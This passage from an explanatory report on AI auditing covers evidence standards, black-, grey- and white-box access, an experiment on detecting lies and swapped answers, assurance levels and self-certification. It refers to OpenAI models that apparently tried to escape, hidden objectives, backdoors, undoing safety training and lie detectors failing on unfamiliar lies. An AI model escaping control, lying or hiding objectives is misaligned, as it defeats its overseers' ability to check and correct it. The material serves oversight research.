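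The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate key findings, and an internal safety group and a board committee oversee the remedies. When OpenAI published the report, it was still reviewing how it had handled the early warnings, so the case was not ready to close.

### Criticism of the review

In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders but object that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". They also doubt that three people could make sense of so much material in six days. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, posted on the forum LessWrong, denies that the report was independent at all, because OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite the team next time.

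METR acknowledges that its researchers worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. The researchers stand by their conclusions and call the review an excellent precedent. Another LessWrong reader replied to the critics that OpenAI had let the team return twice when its data proved inadequate.

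That reply is a fair answer to the complaint about data, since the extra visits greatly improved the reconstruction, but it does not address the complaint about scope, because no number of transcripts would have let the team examine the training, the missed warnings or the remedies. Jackson and Ford report that, after publication, Cotra herself said the public should not have to rely on companies to volunteer access. Three months later, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) still described the team's work as the only external investigation, and noted that the incident had not triggered mandatory reporting.

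### How aviation investigates accidents

One of the LessWrong critics wanted investigators to have the kind of access given to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents and is separate from the aviation regulator.

| | Air accident in the United States | Outside review of the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the inquiry? | The NTSB, under a legal duty | OpenAI, by invitation |
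| Who holds the evidence? | The NTSB, which can take custody of wreckage and flight recorders and issue subpoenas | OpenAI, which supplied data to the team |
| Who controls the report? | The NTSB, after the companies involved have had a chance to comment | METR, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| Who follows up? | The NTSB, which tracks its recommendations and publishes their status | OpenAI |

Aviation investigators also depend on the companies they examine. Engineers from the airline and the manufacturer usually join the inquiry, because few other people know the aircraft as well, but the NTSB directs their work. The NTSB can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations, but the transport secretary must reply within 90 days to those addressed to the department, so a refusal goes on record.

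The NTSB typically publishes a preliminary report within about a month and takes a year or more to conclude what caused an accident. METR's report appeared 36 days after OpenAI disclosed its role, and is easier to defend as a preliminary report than as a final one. But nobody outside OpenAI has a duty to write a final report.

State attorneys general can demand evidence. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and that those of other states asked the company to preserve documents. But they mainly look at whether a company broke the law, which can make its staff less willing to discuss mistakes. Aviation partly separates safety investigations from legal ones, and US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages.

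An AI version of the NTSB would have to deal with models misbehaving inside a company without anyone outside noticing, a problem air accident investigators rarely have. But it could also rerun the system that failed, which is impossible with a crashed aircraft. Investigators with custody of OpenAI's locked model, for example, could run it in a secure setting, change one condition at a time, and see whether it still tried to get out.

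## What evidence does an auditor need, and how much access is enough?

Accountants require evidence to be sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning it is relevant to the claim and reliable. Suppose the hospital group's auditor wants to know whether the CV-screening system handles French CVs properly. Ten thousand scores for English CVs would be plenty of evidence, but irrelevant. A single French CV picked by the developer would be relevant, but it is too little evidence, and it is unreliable because the developer had a reason to pick one the system handles well.

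How much evidence and access an auditor needs depends on how firm a conclusion the auditor wants to give. An accountant who gives "reasonable assurance" states that the company meets the requirement. One who gives "limited assurance" states only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise. Gomez and colleagues apply the same distinction to AI developers, and write that an auditor with less than a minimum level of access can offer only limited assurance.

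### How easily could the auditee shape the evidence?

Most of an auditor's evidence comes from the organisation being audited, which usually wants a good result. The table starts with the kinds of evidence that the organisation could shape most easily.

| Evidence | How the auditee could shape it | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | Staff can write whatever they want readers to believe | Ask for the record behind each statement |
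| Documents | Staff can write them for the audit, or hold some back | Check dates and edit histories, and prefer records that staff made for their own work |
| Interviews | Managers can choose and coach the people who attend | Choose the interviewees and see them separately |
| Logs | Engineers decide what the software records and which part to hand over | Draw the sample directly and compare the totals with another source |
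| Direct tests | The developer can supply a different version, or tune the system to the expected tests | Write new tests, and check that the tested version is the live one |
| The model's internals | The developer would have to fake a large set of numbers that fit together | Run the model from its own files and check for consistency |

The order is approximate. If a company trims a log before exporting it, an unplanned conversation with the engineer who maintains the log may be better evidence than the exported copy.

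Evidence that is hard for the audited organization to shape may still not answer the auditor's question. For example, a model's internals can't show who approved its release, and a record of monthly checks at the hospital group wouldn't reveal that the recruiter was replacing the French CVs with English ones.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff from safety, security, policy and product teams, and to compare how people make decisions with what the policies require. Gomez and colleagues cite audits of the Boeing 737 MAX that found staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures. A protected channel for whistleblowers can reveal problems that staff won't mention in meetings.

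Weaker evidence can still support a narrow conclusion. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, METR reviewed the company's method for testing whether someone could retrain the model to make it dangerous. Gomez and colleagues note that METR worked from documents and never tested the model. The documents were enough to judge the method and recommend improvements, but not to show that the results were right. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied largely on the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions, and identified where the evidence was strong or limited.

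### Evidence at each stage of a system's life

Gomez and colleagues list evidence that an internal auditor at a frontier developer would need for reasonable assurance. The table gives a selection.

| Stage | Evidence | What the auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and strategy | Safety framework, unredacted board minutes, numerical limits on risk | Did the framework ever stop or change a release? Did a release go ahead despite unresolved safety concerns? |
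| Data governance | Records of where the data came from and what the filters removed | Can the auditor trace a worrying output back to its source? Did the filters catch known kinds of harmful content? |
| Model development | Saved copies of the model, history of changes to the training code, bias test results | Does the tested model match the released one? Did anyone make an unauthorised change? |
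| Evaluation before release | Unredacted red-team reports, results of tests for dangerous capabilities | Did the repairs deal with the cause, or only with the prompts that the testers used? Did the testers try hard enough? |
| Monitoring after release | Usage and security logs, incident reports | How did the attackers behave in the attempts that staff blocked? Did each incident lead to a change? |

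A preventive auditor would mainly use the first four rows. A corrective auditor would probably start with the last row and work upwards. For a hiring tool, the auditor would need fewer of these records and would replace some of them. A record of who got the jobs matters far more for a system that scores CVs than the results of dangerous-capability tests.

The list suits internal auditors because, in principle, they can see everything. Outside auditors have to negotiate what they can see, and access to the model is usually the hardest to get.

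### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and read its outputs, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability a language model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access lets the auditor retrain the model and inspect everything inside it, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer).

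*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds a category called outside-the-box access. It covers information about how the developer built and uses the system, such as training data, source code, documentation and internal test results. An auditor could have all of this without being able to query the model.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests miss too much. A system has far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They will probably miss a backdoor that responds only to a rare phrase. They also can't test a filter separately from the model behind it, so if the product refuses a dangerous request, they may not know whether the model or the filter was responsible.

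White-box access makes several other methods possible:

- **Stronger attacks.** An auditor can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the system fail. Without access to the internals, the search is slower and may miss whole types of failure.
- **Retraining.** Researchers have largely undone the safety training of language models with a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who does this can find out what the model could do if a thief or customer retrained it.
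- **Reading the activations.** Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot flatters users by adjusting its answers to their politics. Black-box tests can find examples of flattery, but can't rule it out. If nothing in the activations distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, the auditor has stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't do this.

Access to training data has also let researchers find problems they might never have found by questioning a model. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who found hateful material and images of child abuse in widely used datasets.

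Their paper surveys what these methods can do in research, and its account of auditing practice dates from January 2024. Methods for reading activations were immature, as they acknowledge. Some of the paper's examples also support both sides of the argument over access. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using open models and then tried them on the closed ones, which an auditor with only black-box access could also do. An auditing game that Goyal and colleagues describe provides more direct evidence. A team with a model's weights and training data uncovered an objective that the model's makers had hidden in it, while a team with black-box access did not.

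Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access, which they compare to crash-testing a car without taking it apart. The same training procedure can produce models that behave differently, so an auditor who has read the code and documents still needs to test the particular model people will use. Black-box tests are also cheap to repeat, and they still work after the developer redesigns the system. But Cen and Alur agree that these tests can't reveal what the developer intended or whether it followed good practice. The two papers disagree mainly about how often an auditor needs more than black-box access.

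### Why developers resist

Developers object that deeper access would expose trade secrets, personal data and the model itself. These concerns are reasonable. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards. Documents that explain how a safeguard works could help someone get round it, and an auditor who works for several developers might carry ideas from one to another.

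Refusing deeper access doesn't remove these risks. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used black-box access to extract training data and train rival models on the model's outputs. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on what they know, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

Researchers and journalists who have no contract with the developer usually have the least access. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) criticised the European Union's AI Act for giving them no right to examine models or data.

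### An experiment on access, data and computing power

The argument over access leaves out an auditor's need for data, such as the number of questions the auditor can ask, and for computing power to analyse the answers. In November 2026 Goyal and colleagues published an experiment that varied all three.

The researchers trained a "probe", a small neural network standing in for the auditor, for each combination of access, data and compute. The probe receives the information the auditor would have and outputs a verdict. Access started with the model's output and extended to its hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), beginning with the layer nearest the output. Compute meant the probe's size, measured in parameters (the values that training adjusts). They ran each combination 64 times.

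| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How large is the gap between two groups in the model's average prediction? | Has the developer swapped in the model's answer to some other query? | Is the model lying in this reply? |
| Models under audit | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Access | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Text, word probabilities, hidden layers at six depths |
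| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| What helped most | Data and compute | Access | One hidden layer |

A larger probe reduced the average error in the estimated fairness gap by 0.02 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters, but more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and an auditor can measure outputs without looking inside the model. Similarly, the CV auditor could narrow the uncertainty about selection rates by scoring more applicants, while access to the hidden layers would add little.

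In the manipulated-answers test, a dishonest developer stands between the auditor and the model. When the auditor sends a query, the developer reports the model's answer to a different query, chosen to look plausible. Goyal and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, as the sepsis studies did. In this test, AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

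With only the prediction, the AUROC was about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. A bare "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it. Averaged over amounts of data and compute, the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input may help because it keeps details of the query that later layers discard. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model.

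Even with these gains, the average is only about 0.69, so access made detection possible but not reliable in every setting. An auditor might do better to prevent the swap by running the model directly or sending the same query through an ordinary customer account, which gives the developer less chance to substitute another answer.

**Lies.** The researchers used transcripts in which a language model had to say whether a statement was true. The model was instructed to answer truthfully in some transcripts and to deceive in others. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

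Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Without access to any hidden layers, 3,000 transcripts gave an AUROC of 0.90, slightly worse than the 0.92 from one hidden layer and 100 transcripts. One hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts gave 0.98. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

The results also differed between models. With only the text of the replies, the AUROC was 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma. For Mistral, unlike the others, deeper layers kept improving the results, and more data could make up for not having access to the hidden layers. An access rule that worked for one model might therefore require too much or too little access to another.

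### Why the lie detector is not ready for audits

The researchers then tested the probes on three kinds of lie that the probes had not been trained on. The model denied knowing something when the user stated a harmful purpose, gave a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions, or claimed the opposite of its established description of itself.

With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. For lies under pressure it was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. More data often slightly worsened performance on new lies, and more access sometimes did too. The probes may have learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive, which would not appear when a model lies for another reason.

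An auditor therefore can't take a high score on known lies as evidence that a detector will catch unknown ones. Even on known lies, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can raise many false alarms. It might catch 95% of lies while flagging 5% of honest replies. If 100 of 10,000 replies were lies, it would flag 95 lies and 495 honest replies, so only about one flag in six would be correct.

The experiment has other limits. The fairness and manipulation tasks used tiny models with five inputs and artificial data, and a hiring system might behave differently. The charts comparing pairs of resources show the best of the 64 runs, a result that an auditor with one attempt could not count on. The researchers also used known right answers to train their probes, but an auditor rarely has thousands of replies already labelled as honest or dishonest. However, a better method might achieve more with the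 same access.

The study is still good evidence that the right amount of access depends on the question the auditor is trying to answer. If a developer won't let an auditor inspect the internals of its hiring model, an auditor who wants to estimate a fairness gap could ask for more queries instead. More queries would be a poor substitute if the auditor suspects that the developer is replacing the model's answers.

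### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues set out a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for auditing frontier developers as whole companies. Each level combines a length of time, a depth of access and a set of methods. Each level also includes the access provided by the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
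| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with word probabilities and written reasoning; some internal documents; company statements | The auditor's own tests for dangerous capabilities, limited red-teaming, interviews with key staff | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; records of decisions; staff from several departments | Repeating some of the company's evaluations, extensive red-teaming, checking that audited and deployed models match | Early to mid-2026 |
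| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; relevant internal messages; authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring, and review of major decisions as the company makes them | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; inspection of hardware and buildings at short notice | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams, rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

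The main divide is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At the two lower levels, an auditor can find mistakes and carelessness but assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. An AAL-2 auditor could discover that a company had reported only its favourable test results, but might miss a model the company had hidden. An AAL-3 auditor would compare the company's computing records with its known projects to look for hidden models. AAL-4 is for cases where even a well-resourced company or country might cheat, such as an arms-control agreement on AI.

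Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. They acknowledge that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit by the standards of some other industries.

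To support a claim of AAL-2, an audit report should describe months of work, grey-box access, and company evaluations that the auditor repeated. The six-day outside review of the Hugging Face incident would be far too short to qualify.

The scale helps readers see what an auditor had to take on trust, but it combines several kinds of access into one ranking. The fairness results of Goyal and colleagues suggest that an auditor with a narrow question could reach a firm answer with a low level of access, given enough data. Higher levels matter more when an auditor is trying to find out whether a whole company is hiding something.

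### Secure access to secret material

Developers can let auditors study a model's internals without handing over the model. Casper and colleagues describe a remote service that lets auditors run white-box methods on the developer's computers without being able to copy the weights. Auditors could also write and debug their tests on a mock model and mock data, and the developer's computers would then run the finished tests on the real model. A fully flexible remote service is hard to build, because some internal measurements could help an auditor reconstruct the weights.

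For the most sensitive material, the auditor can work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Gomez and colleagues describe "clean rooms" where auditors can examine files but can't copy text, take screenshots or connect to outside networks. A junior auditor might see only policies, while a specialist works with the model. The developer can also limit how long the access lasts and how many requests the auditor makes. OpenAI limited access in this way when it let Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, read the private reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models to look for signs of scheming.

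Inspections of this kind are routine in some industries. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. Some AI developers now host evaluators inside the company for longer periods, which raises further questions about the evaluators' independence.

The proposals don't fully settle how to monitor auditors without revealing their tests to the developer. Gomez and colleagues want clean rooms to log everything an auditor does, to deter theft. Brundage and colleagues want to stop the developer from watching the tests, because it could train its next model to pass them. A party independent of both the auditor and the developer could hold the logs and open them only if someone suspects a leak.

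Special hardware could also protect both sides by running the auditor's secret tests on the developer's secret model in a sealed part of a chip. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the trials had covered only small systems not in commercial use.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

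A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. For an AI model, the calculation has the form

C(x, w) = y

where x is an input the auditor knows, w is the secret set of weights, y is the output, and C is the procedure that combines x and w. If x is a nurse's CV and y is a score of 71, the proof convinces the auditor that the developer has weights that turn this CV into a score of 71.

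A proof that some set of weights produced a score would show little on its own, because a dishonest developer could make up weights to produce any score it liked. The developer therefore first publishes a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint of the approved model. Each proof then shows that the model with that fingerprint produced the score. The auditor can also commit to the list of test CVs so that the developer can't substitute easier ones.

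This would defeat the manipulation in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, in which the developer reported the model's answer to a different query. The auditor would not need access to the model's hidden layers.

Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, built software to manage such audits and timed its proofs. For a simple model with 110 parameters, each proof took about 0.6 seconds, more than 100,000 times as long as the prediction itself. For image models with up to 3.5 million parameters, a proof took just under eight seconds. If the CV system were that size, proving all 600 scores from the earlier test, which scored 300 CVs under two names each, would take about 80 minutes.

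Proof times were almost the same for image models of 0.4 million and 3.5 million parameters, but the software had padded all the calculations to the same size, so this doesn't mean that proofs for large models will be fast. The language models in the lie-detection experiment had roughly 7,000 to 20,000 times as many parameters as the largest of these image models.

Methods that need less computation require the auditor to trust more. Secure chips add much less delay, between about 5% and 113% in the studies Scaramuzza and colleagues cite, but the auditor has to trust the chip's maker. The developer can also prove only a random sample of answers, which leaves the others with weaker protection.

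A proof also covers only the calculation, so it doesn't show whether the test CVs were well chosen or whether a score of 71 was deserved. The calculation uses slightly rounded numbers, so a result close to a cut-off could differ from the original model's. The developer could also keep producing valid proofs about the approved model while using a different one for customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap and say closing it requires separate checks on the running service.

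### What should an auditor conclude when the auditee refuses access?

Brundage and colleagues recommend that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, assuming that the missing evidence is unfavourable. The company could take the dispute to an independent body. Brundage and colleagues cite financial auditing standards as precedent, but financial auditors are usually more cautious when a company withholds evidence, and either qualify their opinion or decline to give one. They give an adverse opinion only when the evidence shows that the accounts are seriously wrong.

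The consequences for an auditee of refusing an auditor's request depend on what the auditor presumes at the start. Cen and Alur describe an audit as a statistical test of one of two presumptions. An auditor who presumes that the system complies will pass it unless the evidence shows a breach, while an auditor who presumes that it does not comply will fail it unless the evidence shows compliance.

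Suppose a rule limits the difference in selection rates between two groups to five percentage points. The hospital group's system selects 40% of applicants from one group and 30% from the other. The hospital can give the auditor records for either 50 or 1,000 applicants from each group.

| Records handed over | 95% interval for the gap | If the auditor presumes compliance | If the auditor presumes non-compliance |
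|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per group | −9 to 29 points | Pass | Fail |
| 1,000 per group | 6 to 14 points | Fail | Fail |

A hospital does better by handing over fewer records if the auditor presumes it complies until the evidence shows otherwise. Cen and Alur see this problem in New York City's audits of hiring tools, where employers may have an incentive to release as little data as possible.

A presumption of non-compliance removes that reward but can be unfair to small organisations. An employer whose true gap was two points would need records for about 2,000 applicants in each group before the interval was likely to fall below five points. A clinic that hires 30 people a year could not supply that many. The stricter presumption suits large organisations that could easily produce the evidence, and systems whose failure would do serious harm.

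The auditor should also ask why the auditee refused. Suppose the CV system's developer won't share its training data because the CVs contain personal details. The auditor could offer to read them in a secure room or work from a sample with the names and addresses removed. If a contract with the people who supplied the CVs forbids even that, the auditor can report the restriction and leave the training data out of the conclusion. Gomez and colleagues likewise advise auditors to give only limited assurance when they can't get technical access safely, and to explain how the gap affects their findings.

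If the developer rejects every safe option without giving a good reason, the auditor should state prominently in the report that the developer's claims about the data are unsupported. The auditor could still confirm that the system ignores names, because that test needs only inputs and outputs, but should not confirm that the developer had permission to use the CVs. The hospital group could then require the missing evidence before buying the system.

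## What can self-certification establish, and where does it fail?

When a developer certifies its own system, outsiders may never see the evidence. The value of the declaration therefore depends on how well the developer carried out the assessment and what it stands to lose if the declaration is false.

### From requirements to a signed declaration

The developer first lists the requirements that apply, which may come from a law, a technical standard or a customer's contract. Its staff assess the system, correct what falls short and keep the results in a file. Someone with authority then signs a declaration that names the product, the version and the requirements. The developer is liable if the declaration is false.

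Electronics makers routinely certify their own products. In the United States, a company can test a computer monitor for radio interference and declare that it complies, and the Federal Communications Commission can ask for the test records later. But a mobile phone transmits radio signals on purpose, so an approved outside body has to certify it.

The CV-screening system's developer might declare that the current version ignores names, photographs and dates of birth. If that proves false, the hospital group can point to a specific broken promise and claim its money back. It would have a much weaker claim if a brochure had only called the software "fair".

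### The case for trusting the developer

A developer's staff know things about the system that an outsider would need weeks to discover. The CV system's engineers know that their training data came from office-based employers. They can also test a new version the day they finish it. A small company can afford to do this, whereas Brundage and colleagues put the cost of even their lowest level of frontier audit at $300,000 or more.

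Speed matters because AI systems change often. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major frontier models come out roughly every 110 days. METR's outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, described below, covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July and was published 113 days after that date.

Developers can also disclose problems that outsiders would not have known to ask about. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because this one revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. He made this conditional on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst.

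### When do penalties keep declarations honest?

The best argument for self-certification is that a company won't lie if lying costs more than it saves. If *G* is what the company gains from a false declaration, *p* the chance that someone exposes it and *F* the penalty, then lying is a bad bet when

*p* × *F* > *G*

Suppose the CV developer could save $200,000 by skipping its tests on French CVs. If customers had an 80% chance of discovering the omission, any penalty above $250,000 would remove the incentive. If they had a 5% chance, the penalty would have to exceed $4 million. A developer worth $1 million can't pay that, so raising the fine beyond $1 million would make no difference.

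The argument therefore holds only if other people can see failures, the criteria are clear enough to show that a declaration was false, and the company would really have to pay the penalties. The table applies these conditions to a program that copies totals from suppliers' invoices into the hospital's accounts and to a frontier model.

| | Invoice reader | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | It reads at least 99.5% of totals correctly | Its safeguards stop novices from getting serious help with a biological weapon |
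| Would outsiders see a failure? | Yes, because underpaid suppliers complain | Perhaps only after an attack, and investigators might not trace the attack to the model |
| Are the criteria clear? | Yes, anyone with the invoices can count the errors | People disagree about what counts as serious help, and the developer often sets the limit |
| Would the penalty be large enough? | Probably, since a refund and a lost customer would cost more than the tests | The damage could exceed everything the company owns |

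Self-certification works well for the invoice reader, where an outside audit might cost more than the errors it prevented, but it is a poor basis for trusting the frontier model's safeguards. The model's developer could still reasonably certify how fast the model answers, because any customer can time it.

The CV system falls in between. Recruiters never see the suitable applicants it rejects, so the fault with French dates lasted from March to May, when a rejected applicant complained.

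Even a large and certain penalty works only on people who know, or could easily find out, that their declaration is false, so it does little to prevent honest mistakes.

### Conflict of interest and the Boeing 737 MAX

The people who assess a system for its developer usually work alongside colleagues who want to sell it. The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner is one of the best-documented examples of the harm that can result. The aircraft's MCAS software could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and did so repeatedly on two flights that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

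This was delegated certification, not quite self-certification. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the aircraft but let selected Boeing employees check much of the design on its behalf. Boeing still paid and managed them. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

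The final report by the majority staff of the House transportation committee, also from 2020, describes a simulator test that Boeing ran in 2012. A test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. The staff found that four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

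These employees had reason to be cautious about speaking up. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to resolve a criminal charge that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The payment did not help the passengers, and the prospect of a penalty had not made Boeing disclose what it knew.

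One disaster can't show how often delegation fails, since the FAA has used it for many aircraft that flew safely. It is stronger evidence of how delegation can fail, because Boeing's representatives had the expertise and access that make self-certification attractive, and important information still did not reach the regulator. Congress kept delegation in its reforms of December 2020 but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf.

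### Shared blind spots

A developer's assessors can also be honest and wrong. They often trained with the designers, use the same tools and accept the same assumptions.

Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognise and counteract an unwanted MCAS activation within seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement of the aircraft but not the sensor failure that caused it. In the accidents, the failed sensor also set off several other warnings, so the crews faced a much more confusing emergency than the test pilots had.

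The FAA's guidance allowed manufacturers to make similar assumptions about pilots. An outside reviewer trained on the same guidance may therefore miss the same fault as the manufacturer. Outside reviewers help most when they bring different assumptions, for example when they include airline pilots who have never seen the new software.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the security findings in the company's August risk report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, one of the automated filters that look for dangerous content. The company had not noticed the gap earlier and had to revise its past assessment of one category of chemical and biological risk. The disclosure counts in its favour, but any declaration it made during those eleven months would have relied on a flawed safeguard.

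### Who chooses the scope?

A developer's declaration can be true but leave out something important. The CV system's developer might certify that the software reads English CVs accurately and not mention French ones. A hospital manager who sees the certificate may not notice that it doesn't cover French.

Frontier developers face harder choices about scope. In a report dated February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through automating AI research. The argument covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not the newer Claude Mythos Preview. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised the argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. A company that looked only for full automation could truthfully report finding none while its models were already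 improving much faster.

METR also objected that Anthropic's evidence came partly from a survey of its staff, because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such survey questions.

### Classifying a system out of the rules

Stricter rules often apply only above a threshold of risk or novelty, and the developer is often the first to judge whether a system crosses it, as under parts of the European Union's AI Act. The hospital's supplier might describe its CV software as a "sorting aid" to avoid rules for tools that make hiring decisions. That description would be hard to defend when no recruiter reads a CV that scores below 60, but a regulator who never hears about the software can't challenge it.

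Boeing made a choice of this kind with MCAS. The House committee's report cites minutes from 2013 in which staff worried that calling MCAS a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing function, and a Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed.

Anthropic, too, classifies itself when it applies its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets one threshold in the July 2026 version if it observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic defined this threshold, holds most of the data and decides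 when to announce that it has crossed it.

### What the public and private versions said

Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR could also read a private version of the report.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private wording was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

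METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

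Anthropic's public statement that it was below the threshold of 2 matched its central estimate of 1.97, so the statement was not simply false. But the estimate was very close to the threshold, and the public version did not tell readers that the company thought it might be above 2.

### How fast was Anthropic moving?

METR published a second, longer report the same day, 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of the change was due to AI. METR's staff worked on it for 11 weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff examined internal data and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models,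 which it used mostly for data analysis.

The team's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the score's rate of increase since October 2025 with its earlier rate.

| Basis of the estimate | Current rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| The index, in METR's main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
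| The index, under other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. As Brinsa notes, it leaves out the choice of which models to include, so the second row gives a better idea of how uncertain the result is. The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier progress was faster than its own records suggest, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it was. It could also mean that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

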